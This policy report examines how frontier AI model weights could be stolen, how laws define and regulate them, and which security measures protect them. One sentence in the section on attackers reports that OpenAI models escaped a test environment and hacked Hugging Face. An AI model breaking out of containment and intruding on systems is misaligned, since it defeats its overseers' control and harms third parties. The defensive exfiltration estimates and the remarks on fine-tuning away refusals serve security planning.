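# Securing AI Model Weights: Reporting Duties, Inspection and Government Custody

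## What model weights are and who might steal them

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, turns one piece of text into another through a very long series of multiplications and additions, and the weights are the numbers it multiplies by and adds. They start out random. The training program gives the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual word, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. After training, the weights contain what the model has learned. The developer, the company that trained the model, stores them as files, and anyone who copies those files has a copy of the model.

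This report is about weights that developers keep secret, especially those of frontier models, the most capable of their time. It leaves out published weights, because guarding one copy is pointless once anybody can download another. Politicians in Washington now treat the theft of secret weights as a danger to national security. The Chinese government seems to be moving the same way. According to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), Chinese authorities met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai and discussed tougher penalties for AI technology theft under the national security law.

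### Expensive to make, cheap to copy

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND that gave the field much of its vocabulary, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023. The money pays for thousands of years of processor time, which developers fit into months by running many processors at once. Developers also need data and research to make the training worthwhile. Someone who copies the weights gets the trained model without needing any of these.

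The size of the file is easy to work out. Take a model with one trillion parameters (the learned numbers) and give each of them 8 bits, which is one byte. The file is then a trillion bytes, or 1 terabyte, and fits on a portable drive. Over a connection that carries 1 gigabit per second, its 8 trillion bits take 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. At 16 bits per parameter everything doubles. For a real model to set beside this, the Chinese company Moonshot puts its Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters, according to HaystackID's *DoorDash AI inquiry turns model selection into a governance test*. At 8 bits each that makes 2.8 terabytes and a little over six hours on the same connection. (Moonshot published those weights in July 2026, so nobody needs to steal them.)

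A few hours is short, but it gives the defender some time to notice the transfer. RAND considers the files' large size an advantage for the defender, because a transfer of terabytes is easier to notice than a stolen document and no engineer can memorize a trillion numbers.

After stealing the weights, a thief needs two more things to run the model. One is the architecture, the plan of how the numbers fit together, which is small, hard to keep secret and perhaps recoverable from the structure of the weights. The other is computing power, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words). At that price, the reported cost of training GPT-4 would pay for more than ten trillion words.

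The thief also escapes the developer's safeguards. Ordinary customers use a model with secret weights through the developer's servers, where the developer can screen requests, keep logs, block answers and close accounts. Those controls are separate programs, so the stolen file doesn't include them. Developers also train their models to refuse certain requests, and this training is stored in the weights. But anyone who holds the weights can train them further, a process called fine-tuning, which can remove refusals or add skills. The developer cannot recall the stolen copy or switch it off.

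A thief who steals a model's weights doesn't get the rest of the company, including its staff and chips. The stolen model stays as it was on the day of the theft while the developer's staff go on to the next one, so the thief's advantage shrinks with time. Chips may also be hard to get. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*, an issue of an AI policy newsletter, reports that Liang Wenfeng, head of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, told investors he needed 200,000 Huawei 950 chips to train a frontier model and Huawei could give him 16,000. His remarks leaked in July 2026. Stolen weights would spare a company in that position the training run, which is a large benefit, but it would still need chips to serve millions of customers or train a successor. A chip shortage matters much less to a thief who wants the model for a handful of hacking operations.

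### Other routes to the same abilities

A rival can also copy a model's abilities without access to the weights file. In distillation, a company asks another company's model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* describes this as an older "teacher" model training a newer "student", often at much lower cost. In February 2026 the American developer Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating 16 million exchanges with its Claude model through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). Each account averaged under 700 exchanges, which one busy customer could produce.

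Sources disagree about how much distillation achieves. In a joint report from November 2026, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Transformer was more careful in July, writing that nobody knew how much of Kimi K3's advanced abilities came from distillation and how much from its makers' ingenuity.

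"Theft" sometimes refers to distillation, which mimics a model without copying its weights. RAND lists distillation among the ways to steal weights because its study covers mimicry as well as copying, and the bill before the House that would punish distillation is called the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. A headline about stolen models may therefore not involve a stolen file. In what follows, "theft" means taking the weights themselves.

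A thief could instead steal know-how. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's sequel to the 2024 report, covers the techniques and design ideas that make models better or cheaper. It cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is nearly a threefold gain in efficiency each year. A thief who steals such a technique still needs chips, data and engineers to train a model, but can use the technique on every model they train afterwards.

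Insights are much harder to contain than weights. A developer can keep weights on a few servers and off laptops, but insights exist in code, documents, chat messages and the memories of everyone who worked on them. Some of the most valuable insights are short enough to leak through an overheard phone call. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think complete isolation is extremely difficult and possibly infeasible. The two problems overlap because a stolen weight file can reveal some of the methods that produced it.

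So even if the weights were perfectly protected, a determined rival would still have two ways to catch up. The reason to guard weights in particular is that stealing them immediately gives the rival the whole model at full strength, which neither alternative does.

### Who the thieves might be

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and frontier developer staff, and assembled 38 attack vectors (ways of getting at weights) in nine categories. Some are routine computer crime, such as exploiting outdated software or using a stolen password. Others involve bribing or extorting people, or compromising suppliers whose products the developer relies on. A few are physical, up to an armed break-in. RAND included a method if it found a real case, most of the experts who commented thought it likely, or several experts said they knew of cases that are not public.

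Developers can't decide how much security they need just by knowing the attack methods, so RAND sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and matched each to a security level, SL1 to SL5.

| Attacker class | Rough size of the operation | Typical attackers | Level that should stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks | SL1 |
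| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual hackers, groups making a low-priority attempt | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; also insiders, with fewer resources but real access | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 people of varied skills, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | Many state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies | SL4 |
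| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, several years, up to $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5 |

Under RAND's definitions, a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely thwart" all or most attackers of the class it is meant to stop, while at SL5 one need only be able to claim this plausibly. The levels are also based on expert judgement, which is least reliable for attacks by states. RAND's experts agreed far more about what amateurs and criminals can do than about what states can do, though they did agree that insiders are a serious danger.

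Two assumptions in the scheme matter for government policy. RAND mostly assumes that the attacker is a foreign state working in secret, and warns that developers will have a significantly harder time in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating domestically. It also measures attackers by their people, time and money, and AI is changing how much they can do with those resources. In July 2026 OpenAI's own models got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* quotes unnamed people familiar with the matter who said that even a talented hacker would typically have needed a couple of weeks. This is one incident and an anonymous estimate, and the models were running without their usual safeguards. But a thief could also run a stolen copy without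 safeguards, so one successful theft could reduce the people, time and money needed for the next. The dollar figures in the table are probably best read as 2024 prices.

### The public record

Few thefts of weights are known. RAND found one case, "arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites press reports about a Meta language model in March 2023 and one from the French developer Mistral in January 2024.

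The incidents of 2026 mostly involved documents, model access and code rather than weights. In March a misconfigured publishing system at Anthropic exposed nearly 3,000 internal documents, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026). The next month outsiders used a contractor's employee's access rights to reach Mythos, which Anthropic had restricted to selected partners. Inc. Russia, relaying Bloomberg, reports that the outsiders belonged to a private online group that hunts for unreleased models, and that Anthropic had found no sign of a direct break-in to its main internal systems. They could use the model, but nothing in that account suggests they had a copy. In September somebody offered Mistral's code for sale. Amir (2026), in *Mistral denies a fresh security breach*, thought it looked a lot like material from a leak in May.

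The closest case to an actual theft was at Fireworks AI, an American start-up that holds models and data for its customers. According to *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026), a Chinese-language news report, the company noticed on 6 October that someone was misusing internal credentials. In its first notice, it said it had detected no unauthorised access to customers' models or data sets. On 24 October intruders got into one of its development machines through a breach at a cloud supplier, and on 10 November the company confirmed that outsiders had reached some customers' data sets and incomplete model weights. The weights belonged to customers' models, and a partial set may be useless, but outsiders did gain access to them. The case also shows that a company's first account of a breach can differ greatly from its later one.

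In late April 2026, US senators wrote to nine AI companies to ask whether they could prevent Chinese actors from stealing their models and whether they had policies for notifying the government of security threats (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). In the letter to Amazon, quoted in Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026), they also asked how many Chinese nationals had privileged access to weights.

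On 30 September Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to access the companies' weights illegally, and for an account of the companies' defences. Reuters saw the letters. Its reporter Alper noted that few cases of stolen weights were known, in the French version of the story, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters.

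The short record of thefts is only slightly reassuring. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the victim sees nothing missing, and a spy service that has a rival's model gains by keeping quiet about it. Many of the national-security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and the report adds that most sophisticated intrusions go undiscovered for years. Even less patient thieves can go unnoticed for a while. Intruders took customers' prompts from AI hosting firms for months before researchers caught them, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026).

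The lack of any report that a state has stolen a frontier model is probably only weak evidence that none has. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one starts with a 20% chance that such a theft has happened, and that a theft would have had a 10% chance of coming to light by now. Finding no report then lowers the 20% to about 18%. If a theft had a 90% chance of coming to light, finding no report would lower it to about 2%. The 90% figure is the better guide for a leaker who posts the file online, since posting it makes the leak public, but the 10% figure is probably closer for a state.

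None of this is evidence that thefts have happened. The distillation campaigns are weak evidence against it, because a company with Claude's weights would have little reason to run thousands of fake accounts to question Claude, although a spy service might have the weights and not share them. The public doesn't know whether any weights have been stolen, and governments may not know much more unless developers tell them.

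### What a state can demand

A government can require four things of a developer that keeps its weights secret. The developer may have to report, to an authority or to the public, which models it holds, how it protects them or what has gone wrong. It may have to protect the weights to a stated standard, such as one of RAND's levels. It may have to admit outside inspectors, who check its security through audits, site visits or test attacks. It may also have to hand over a copy of the weights. If a state body then holds weights it can run, or controls the only copies, the arrangement is government custody.

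A law can impose any of these without the others. It may require a developer to describe its security but not to improve it, or to meet a standard without being inspected. The first three leave the weights where they are. Handing over a copy puts them in a second place, with its own staff and network, unless the developer gives up the original.

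## What counts as the weights when a system keeps changing

A state that makes any of these four demands has to define in law which files count as "the weights" and how far a file can change before it becomes a different model. A developer holds thousands of related files, adds more every week and runs its product on whichever works best at the time.

### The files that one model leaves behind

Take a model with one trillion parameters and suppose that its developer trains it on 20 trillion tokens. Laws on frontier models mostly measure them by the number of arithmetic operations in their training. A technical note in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule from the American export-control office, shows how to estimate that number. Passing one item of data forward through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a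 multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training therefore needs six operations per parameter per token, and 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ comes to 1.2 × 10²⁶. Several American texts draw their line at 10²⁶, so this model lands just above it. (Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, which lowers the count for the same file size.)

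Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that training runs routinely fail partway. The developer then restarts from an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights. Saving one every two hours over a 90-day run produces 1,080 checkpoints, though the developer may delete most of them. The late ones are nearly as useful as the finished model. If training proceeds at a steady pace and passes 10²⁶ operations on day 75, a thief who takes the checkpoint from day 74 gets a model with 82% of its training. A rule that applies only after 10²⁶ operations have been performed doesn't cover that checkpoint.

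Fine-tuning follows this long first stage, which is called pre-training. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite industry observers who estimated in 2025 that all training after pre-training took 10 to 20% of a model's computation, up from roughly 1% when lawmakers first proposed computation thresholds. From one checkpoint, a developer can make a chat version, a coding version and an internal version that refuses no requests. A spy would probably want the internal version, but all three are the same size and took almost the same computation, so neither measure distinguishes it from the others.

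The developer also compresses the model so that it costs less to run, by rounding its parameters, which engineers call quantization. At 4 bits per parameter, the trillion-parameter file shrinks to half a terabyte. Each parameter can then have only 16 possible values, so almost none keeps its original value. The compressed copy usually performs a little worse, but it needs fewer chips to run and can be sent over a 1-gigabit connection in 67 minutes, compared with four and a half hours for the 16-bit file.

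An adapter is a much smaller file. Models store most of their weights in large grids of numbers called matrices. A matrix with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns holds about 67 million parameters. Instead of retraining all of them, a developer can keep the matrix fixed and train two thin ones beside it, one of 8,192 by 16 and the other of 16 by 8,192. Multiplying these two gives a full-size matrix of corrections, which is added to the original. The pair, called a rank-16 adapter, has 262,144 parameters, about 0.4% as many as the original matrix, but can still change how the model behaves.

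If adapters in the same proportion were added to every matrix of the trillion-parameter model, they would take up about 4 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter. A thief could transfer that file out in half a minute. The file is useless without the original weights, but a thief who already has those needs only the adapter to bring an old copy up to date. The size of the full weights, which RAND counted as an advantage for the defender, gives little protection against this kind of theft.

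Training an adapter for this model on ten million tokens of examples takes at most 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, one two-millionth of the compute used in the original training. Merging takes even less. A developer averages two fine-tuned versions number by number, so a parameter that is 0.30 in one and 0.34 in the other becomes 0.32. Merging a trillion parameters this way takes about two trillion operations and no training, and it produces a working model whose numbers appear in neither version.

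A distilled model may have a different architecture and a tenth of the original's parameters, and none of its weights are copied from the original. Whether it counts as a version of the original depends on whether the law defines a version by the weight file or by the model's abilities.

This is awkward for a register that identifies models by cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint, often 256 bits long, that a program calculates from every bit of a file. Changing one bit of the file produces a completely different hash, so hashes can show that two files are identical but not that they are nearly identical. If each training step uses 20 million tokens, the run has a million steps, and a registered hash stops matching the model in training within about eight seconds. Saving the finished weights in another format also changes the hash, even if the model's behaviour stays the same.

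### Abilities that are not in the file

A system can also gain abilities while its weights, and their hash, stay the same. The developer can give the model written instructions before each conversation, connect it to tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code, keep notes from earlier sessions for it to read, or let it compute for longer before it answers. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was an early product built around longer computation, and the same model does better on many tasks when it has more time. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention a talk in which the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown likened the gain to a 100,000-fold improvement in efficiency. Brown was describing his own company's method, but they also note that o3-mini, a small model, matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding only a few months after o1 came out.

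Leaving these extras out of the definition does little harm when the concern is theft, because a thief with the weights can rebuild much of the rest. Instructions are short, tools are mostly ordinary software, and anyone with enough chips can give the model more time to think. The omission matters more to an official who wants to know what a registered model can do. A test from March may badly understate what the same weights can do in September, after the developer has given the model better tools.

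Continued learning is harder to handle because legal duties usually attach to an event, such as the end of training, a release or a major update. Suppose a model keeps learning from its work, and its developer uses 10²³ operations a day for this. Each day adds less than 0.1% to the computation used in the original training. After 400 days the additions equal a third of the original computation, although nobody has finished or released a new model during that time.

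If everything a model computes while in use counted as training, the total would measure its popularity as much as its ability. Running the trillion-parameter model forward takes about 2 × 10¹² operations per token, so 50 trillion tokens of ordinary use would add another 10²⁶ operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise this problem and suggest that a law might distinguish the dense updates of initial training from the sparser ones after release, though they doubt that the boundary would stay clear.

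### Five legal wordings on the same cases

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, called a model weight a numerical parameter within an AI model that "helps determine the model's outputs". The definition covered these numbers however they were produced, including by rounding or averaging, and it applied even to the weights of a spam filter. This breadth was tolerable because the order's duties for developers had a separate computation threshold. It is unclear whether the definition covered an adapter stored apart from its model, since the adapter's numbers are not "within" a model until somebody attaches them.

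The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote a more careful definition in January 2025. Its entry 4E091 placed export controls on the weights of secret models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. It defined parameters as any values learned during training, and counted both pre-training and fine-tuning as training. The entry does not cover the day-74 checkpoint. It probably covers the adapter, because the adapter's values are learned and belong to a model that meets the threshold. It probably also covers the compressed and merged copies, although a lawyer could argue that no training run learned those exact numbers.

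4E091 also covered distillation. If more than 10% of a model's training operations used unpublished data from one other model (the teacher), the exporter had to add the operations spent generating that data. If the teacher's weights were secret, the exporter also had to add the operations used to train it. Suppose a student model was trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, half of them on answers from the trillion-parameter model. Its own training is far below the control threshold, but adding the teacher's 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations brings the total to at least 1.4 × 10²⁶, so the student is controlled. It would not be controlled if only 9% of its training operations had used those answers. Checkpoints and fine-tuned variants of one teacher counted as a single model, so a developer couldn't stay under 10% by dividing the questions among them.

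The entry had two exemptions based on published models. The first covered a model derived from published weights, unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the training operations, whichever was higher. The second covered any unpublished model trained with less computation than it would take to match the best published one. That second threshold would have risen as published models improved, and officials would have had to keep judging how capable the best one was.

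Exporters never had to comply with these rules, because the Commerce Department announced in May 2025, two days before the compliance date, that it would not enforce them. According to *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision by the GAO, Congress's audit office, Commerce had only begun the process of rescinding the rule, and a year later 4E091 was still in the Code of Federal Regulations, legally in effect but unenforced. The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* (June 2026) is therefore slightly inaccurate in describing the rule as rescinded.

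Senators Hawley and Blumenthal used looser wording in S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill lists "model weights or other adjustable parameters" among the things a developer might have to give the Energy Department, but defines neither term. "Other adjustable parameters" includes adapters and, read literally, could also include the temperature, a setting for how random a model's answers are. The bill covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and anyone who "substantially modifies" one, but it doesn't define that phrase either. A company that adds 2% more training to the example model can't tell from the text whether it has become a covered developer. The bill handles unfinished models better than 4E091 because it covers developers who have taken steps to start a training run.

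California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets the same threshold but specifies what counts toward it: the original run plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material modifications. A model that starts at 9.5 × 10²⁵ crosses the threshold once its developer has added 5 × 10²⁴ more, even in twenty small steps. Cumulative counting works well for gradual change, but it is less clear how it applies when an outsider does the last step. If the original run counts toward the outsider's total, a start-up that trains a small adapter for the example model would be treated as having a frontier model.

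The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose AI models treat changes by the original developer differently from changes by anyone else. Whatever the developer does to its own model, before or after release, it remains the same model, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick. An outside company becomes a "provider", with a developer's duties, only if it changes the model significantly. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this happens only in exceptional circumstances, when the modification uses more than one third of the original training computation.

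For the example model, that threshold is 4 × 10²⁵ operations. A 2% modification uses 2.4 × 10²⁴, which is far below it. Yet 2% is enough for 400 billion tokens of further training, which can change the model a great deal, and the adapter above needed only a tiny fraction of that. The amount of computation used to modify a model is therefore a poor guide to the modification's effect.

A modifier who can't find out or estimate the original model's training computation uses a substitute threshold. For models that the EU considers a systemic risk, it is one third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains. A 3% modification of the example model, at 3.6 × 10²⁴, would exceed this substitute even though it is less than a tenth of what the normal threshold allows. Developers of secret models often keep their training computation secret too, so an outside modifier's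 legal status may depend on what the developer chooses to disclose.

A new provider's paperwork covers only its own modification, but one that modifies a systemic-risk model enough to cross the line owes the full set of systemic-risk duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. Below the line, it owes none of those duties as a provider. This gap matters less for secret weights, since outsiders usually fine-tune them on the developer's servers, but a business partner that hosts a licensed copy could modify it without taking on those duties.

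| Wording | Checkpoint from day 74 | 4-bit copy | Adapter stored separately | Student distilled with 2 × 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Covered | Covered | Unclear | Covered, like any model's weights |
| 4E091 | Not covered | Probably covered | Probably covered | Covered if over 10% of training used the teacher's data |
| S. 2938 | Developer covered, file unclear | Probably covered | Probably covered | Not covered |
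| SB 53 | Developer covered, file unclear | Probably covered | Unclear | Not covered |
| EU guidelines | Same model | Same model | Same model if the developer made it | A new model, above the EU's 10²⁵ line by itself |

These are interpretations of the texts, which courts have had few chances to test. The EU's rules handle these cases best, partly because their threshold is ten times lower and partly because they don't depend on whether the developer's own next version is a new model.

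On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that named two products instead of using a general definition. It required a licence to export the "Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model" or release them to foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Commerce later withdrew the requirement, according to Fox Business (*Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

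A product name is easy to read, but the developer chooses it and can put it on any file. The letter also did not clearly distinguish the weights from the service. A foreign customer who types a question gets an answer but never touches the file. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology". According to the Harvard Law Review essay, it is doubtful that such access is an export under the existing rules, while access to the weights themselves probably is a release of technology. Commerce could reply that a customer with enough answers can distil the model. That risk is real, but a rule against it has to govern accounts and questions, since guarding the file does not prevent distillation through the service.

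### Too narrow to protect, too broad to administer

A critic could argue from cases like these that any legal definition will cover too little or too much. A law that names a finished file misses the checkpoint from the week before and the compressed copy on the next server. A law that covers everything derived from the model reaches the start-up with a 4-gigabyte adapter and perhaps every student model that learned from a few of the original's answers. Computation thresholds were meant to settle this with a number, but the law must then define which operations count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count operations twice when a run fails and restarts, and whether it should count an experimental technique that added nothing. Developers near the threshold have a reason to prefer the answer that keeps them under it, and two states could answer differently.

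Part of this objection has little force for the companies with the most valuable weights, because the most powerful models soon pass whatever threshold a legislature picks, as Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves acknowledge. Disputes over restarted runs matter to firms just below the threshold. The harder problem is that small models keep becoming more capable, and a definition based on training computation leaves them out entirely.

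Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the company instead of defining models. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the past calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare AI companies to banks, whose products change quickly and can become risky overnight through a failure inside the firm, rather than to drug makers, whose products stay the same once they ship. A covered company would report regularly on all the models it is training, storing or deploying. It would also report whenever it made a decision likely to increase capability substantially, whether or not anyone called the result a new model.

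Basing the duty on a developer's spending would solve much of this problem for weight security. A billion-dollar developer would have to protect the day-74 checkpoint, the adapters and the version without refusals because it holds them. The duty could also extend to algorithmic secrets and staff vetting, which no definition of weights covers. Companies might split their spending among subsidiaries to stay under the threshold, but Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that corporate and banking law has tools to counter this, and that so few firms work at the frontier that the attempt would be obvious.

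Ball and Ramakrishnan's reply is less convincing on copies held outside the developer. In autumn 2026, intruders at Fireworks AI reached incomplete weights belonging to its customers. A host like this may spend far less than $1 billion on AI research and still store files worth stealing. The two also concede that their approach may not be adequate if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer for that case. Within a covered company, someone must still decide which files need protection against the best spy services and which need only an ordinary password policy. The pair's reporting trigger also requires a judgement about what makes a gain "substantial", but an official can ask for that judgement without first deciding where one model ends and the next begins. A law can also combine the two approaches, as SB 53 does by reserving its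 heavier duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

A second possibility is to regulate the buildings. If a law requires a site's operator to guard whatever weights are inside, the weights can change every eight seconds without requiring a new filing. Which weights are covered then depends on how the law defines a site. A defunct Senate bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), would have covered data centres for training frontier models if the data centres had a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second.

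The example model needs less. Finishing 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days takes about 39,000 chips that each deliver 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. If each chip's theoretical maximum is 10¹⁵ operations per second, the whole site's is 3.9 × 10¹⁹, less than half the bill's threshold for computing capacity, even though the model it trains exceeds the bill's model threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Lowering the capacity threshold would cover that site, but not an office with a backup drive or the smaller sites that only serve customers. A rule based on where the weights are kept works better, because storing a terabyte doesn't require a supercomputer. Such a rule again has to define weights, but only well enough for a guard to know what must not leave. It also has to cover the connections between sites, because files can move over them.

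The remaining option is lineage, under which a file is covered if it descends from a covered model, regardless of its size or how little work went into the change. Compressed, merged and fine-tuned copies are all covered without a new calculation. The EU's treatment of a developer's own versions as a single lifecycle is a rule of this kind, as was the 10% rule in 4E091.

It is hard to decide how much training on another model's output should bring a model under the law. Nearly any model trained on recent internet text has been trained on some output from earlier models, so a law without a cut-off would eventually cover nearly all of them. A cut-off would exempt the student at 9%. Ball and Ramakrishnan add the case of a covered model that helps to discover a new architecture, which the developer then uses to train a small model. No data or weights passed between the two, yet the small model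 might not exist without the large one. Derivation is also hard to prove. Someone with both files can usually recognize a light fine-tune, because it keeps most of its parent's weights. A distilled student keeps none of them, so an official has to rely on the developer's records, which a thief won't have kept.

### Why registers and copies go out of date

For a duty to secure a site, defining the weights broadly adds little burden. The developer can guard every file from which someone could run or rebuild the model, including adapters and partial copies, so nobody has to decide which checkpoint was the real model. If that takes in a few hundred worthless checkpoints, the developer needs some extra secure storage and can delete the ones it doesn't need.

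A register that identifies weights by their hashes needs a new entry every time the weights change. A developer that keeps 20 versions in service and updates each one weekly would add 1,040 entries a year, not counting training checkpoints. A coarser register, listing the developer's name, the model family and the sites that hold it, would stay accurate for months. Officials could use it to find out whom to call, but not to determine whether a file found on a foreign server came from that company.

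Hashes do have a modest use as a record of which file somebody tested. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, suggests something like this for published models in the Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* (2026). He argues that a government test of a published model could be obsolete within days, because users fine-tune and compress it and connect it to tools, whereas a closed developer can submit "a defined artifact" for review before release. That is true on the day of the review, but the closed developer can make all the same changes afterwards. It fully controls those changes and could report them, which nobody can do for a published file, but the test result still becomes outdated in much the same way.

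A deposited copy also goes out of date, and it is harder to keep current. If the developer updates its model every week and deposits a copy every quarter, the government's version is up to 13 weeks old and on average more than six. It also lacks the live product's tools, instructions and memory unless the developer supplies those and keeps them current. Depositing every checkpoint of the example run would mean transferring more than a thousand terabytes, and a model that learned continuously would need a permanent connection from the developer's servers to the state's. Last quarter's file would still be worth stealing, even though it would be of little use to an evaluator who wants to know what the public is using today.

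## What protecting weights takes

A developer can earn money from a model only while its weights are loaded in the memory of running machines, and researchers need the model for their experiments. The developer therefore can't protect the weights by locking them away, and every defence against theft also hinders some people with good reasons to use the model.

### Fewer copies, fewer people, fewer commands

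The cheapest defence is to keep fewer copies. RAND points out that strong protection around one server does not protect a second copy on a weaker one. Under its benchmark, developers at SL2 and above keep weights on servers and off laptops, and either block stray copies or search for them regularly. This stops a thief from getting the weights from a lost laptop or a forgotten test machine. Researchers lose some convenience because they can no longer copy a model to whatever machine is free. Some developers were slow to make even this change, according to *Security* (Thiergart, 2025), a conference talk that mentions weights on researchers' laptops. Lisa Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, which works on how American developers could reach SL5, the top level.

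Reducing the number of people with access leaves fewer targets for bribery, extortion and password theft. If, hypothetically, each authorised person had a 0.1% chance per year of selling access or losing a password to a spy, the chance of at least one failure in a year would be 39% with 500 people and 2% with 20. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified.

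A narrow interface eases that dispute. The developer puts a small program between its staff and the weights. The program accepts only a few commands, such as running the model on a text or fine-tuning it on a data set, and none of them returns the parameters. For example, 500 people can use the model while only 20 have access to the file. An intruder with a researcher's password gets no further than the researcher would. The remaining danger is a flaw in the program itself, so RAND, which introduces this measure at SL3, wants as little outside code in it as possible. The interface mainly hinders researchers who study a model's internal workings, because they often need to read the parameters directly.

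### A limit on what can leave

A thief who gets past these defences still has to copy the weights out. The developer can slow that down by capping how fast data may leave the machines that hold them. At 1 megabit (a million bits) per second, a terabyte takes about 93 days to transfer, compared with 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second. RAND wants the cap in hardware from SL4 onwards, because at that level it no longer trusts software to enforce it. An intruder who controls a computer can change its settings but can't speed up a slow physical link remotely.

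The cap works best on large files. Transferring a 4-bit copy of the trillion-parameter model out would take 46 days, but a 4-gigabyte adapter would take under nine hours.

A low cap on outgoing data is hard to keep when a service has many customers. If each token of an answer takes 4 bytes and a customer receives 50 tokens per second, each customer uses 1,600 bits per second, and a 1-megabit-per-second link can serve 625 people at once. A service with a million simultaneous conversations has to send out 1.6 gigabits per second, which is enough to transfer a terabyte in 83 minutes. A thief who disguises the weights as ordinary answers and uses only a tenth of that traffic would need 14 hours to take a terabyte.

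The developer could split the service into 1,000 sealed clusters, each with its own 1.6-megabit-per-second link. Stealing the weights through one link would take 58 days. But each cluster needs its own copy, so the developer would have to guard 1,000 copies. A thief inside ten clusters could also take a tenth of the weights from each and finish in under six days.

The experts who spoke to RAND disagreed sharply about these bandwidth caps. Some called them extremely useful and said they hardly limit legitimate use, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Both groups may be right, but about different machines. One megabit per second is enough for a research cluster that sends out test scores and charts, but too little for a popular chatbot.

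### Protection while the model runs

Ordinary encryption protects a file in storage or in transit. But a chip has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and anyone who controls the operating system may then be able to read them from memory. Confidential computing decrypts the weights only inside a sealed area that the rest of the machine can't read. Before the developer releases the decryption key, the chip has to prove that it is genuine and running approved software. It does so with a digital signature made using a secret key that the manufacturer built in.

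Confidential computing, which runs the model in a sealed area of the chip, stops a dishonest administrator at a cloud company or a hacker who has taken over the host computer. In 2024 RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that it was the best next step, although it wasn't yet ready for everyday use. The developer needs chips that support it and has to trust their manufacturer. It doesn't stop an attacker who physically opens the chip or infers secrets from its timing or radio emissions. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls for stronger hardware protection because these sealed areas aren't secure enough for highly sensitive national-security sites.

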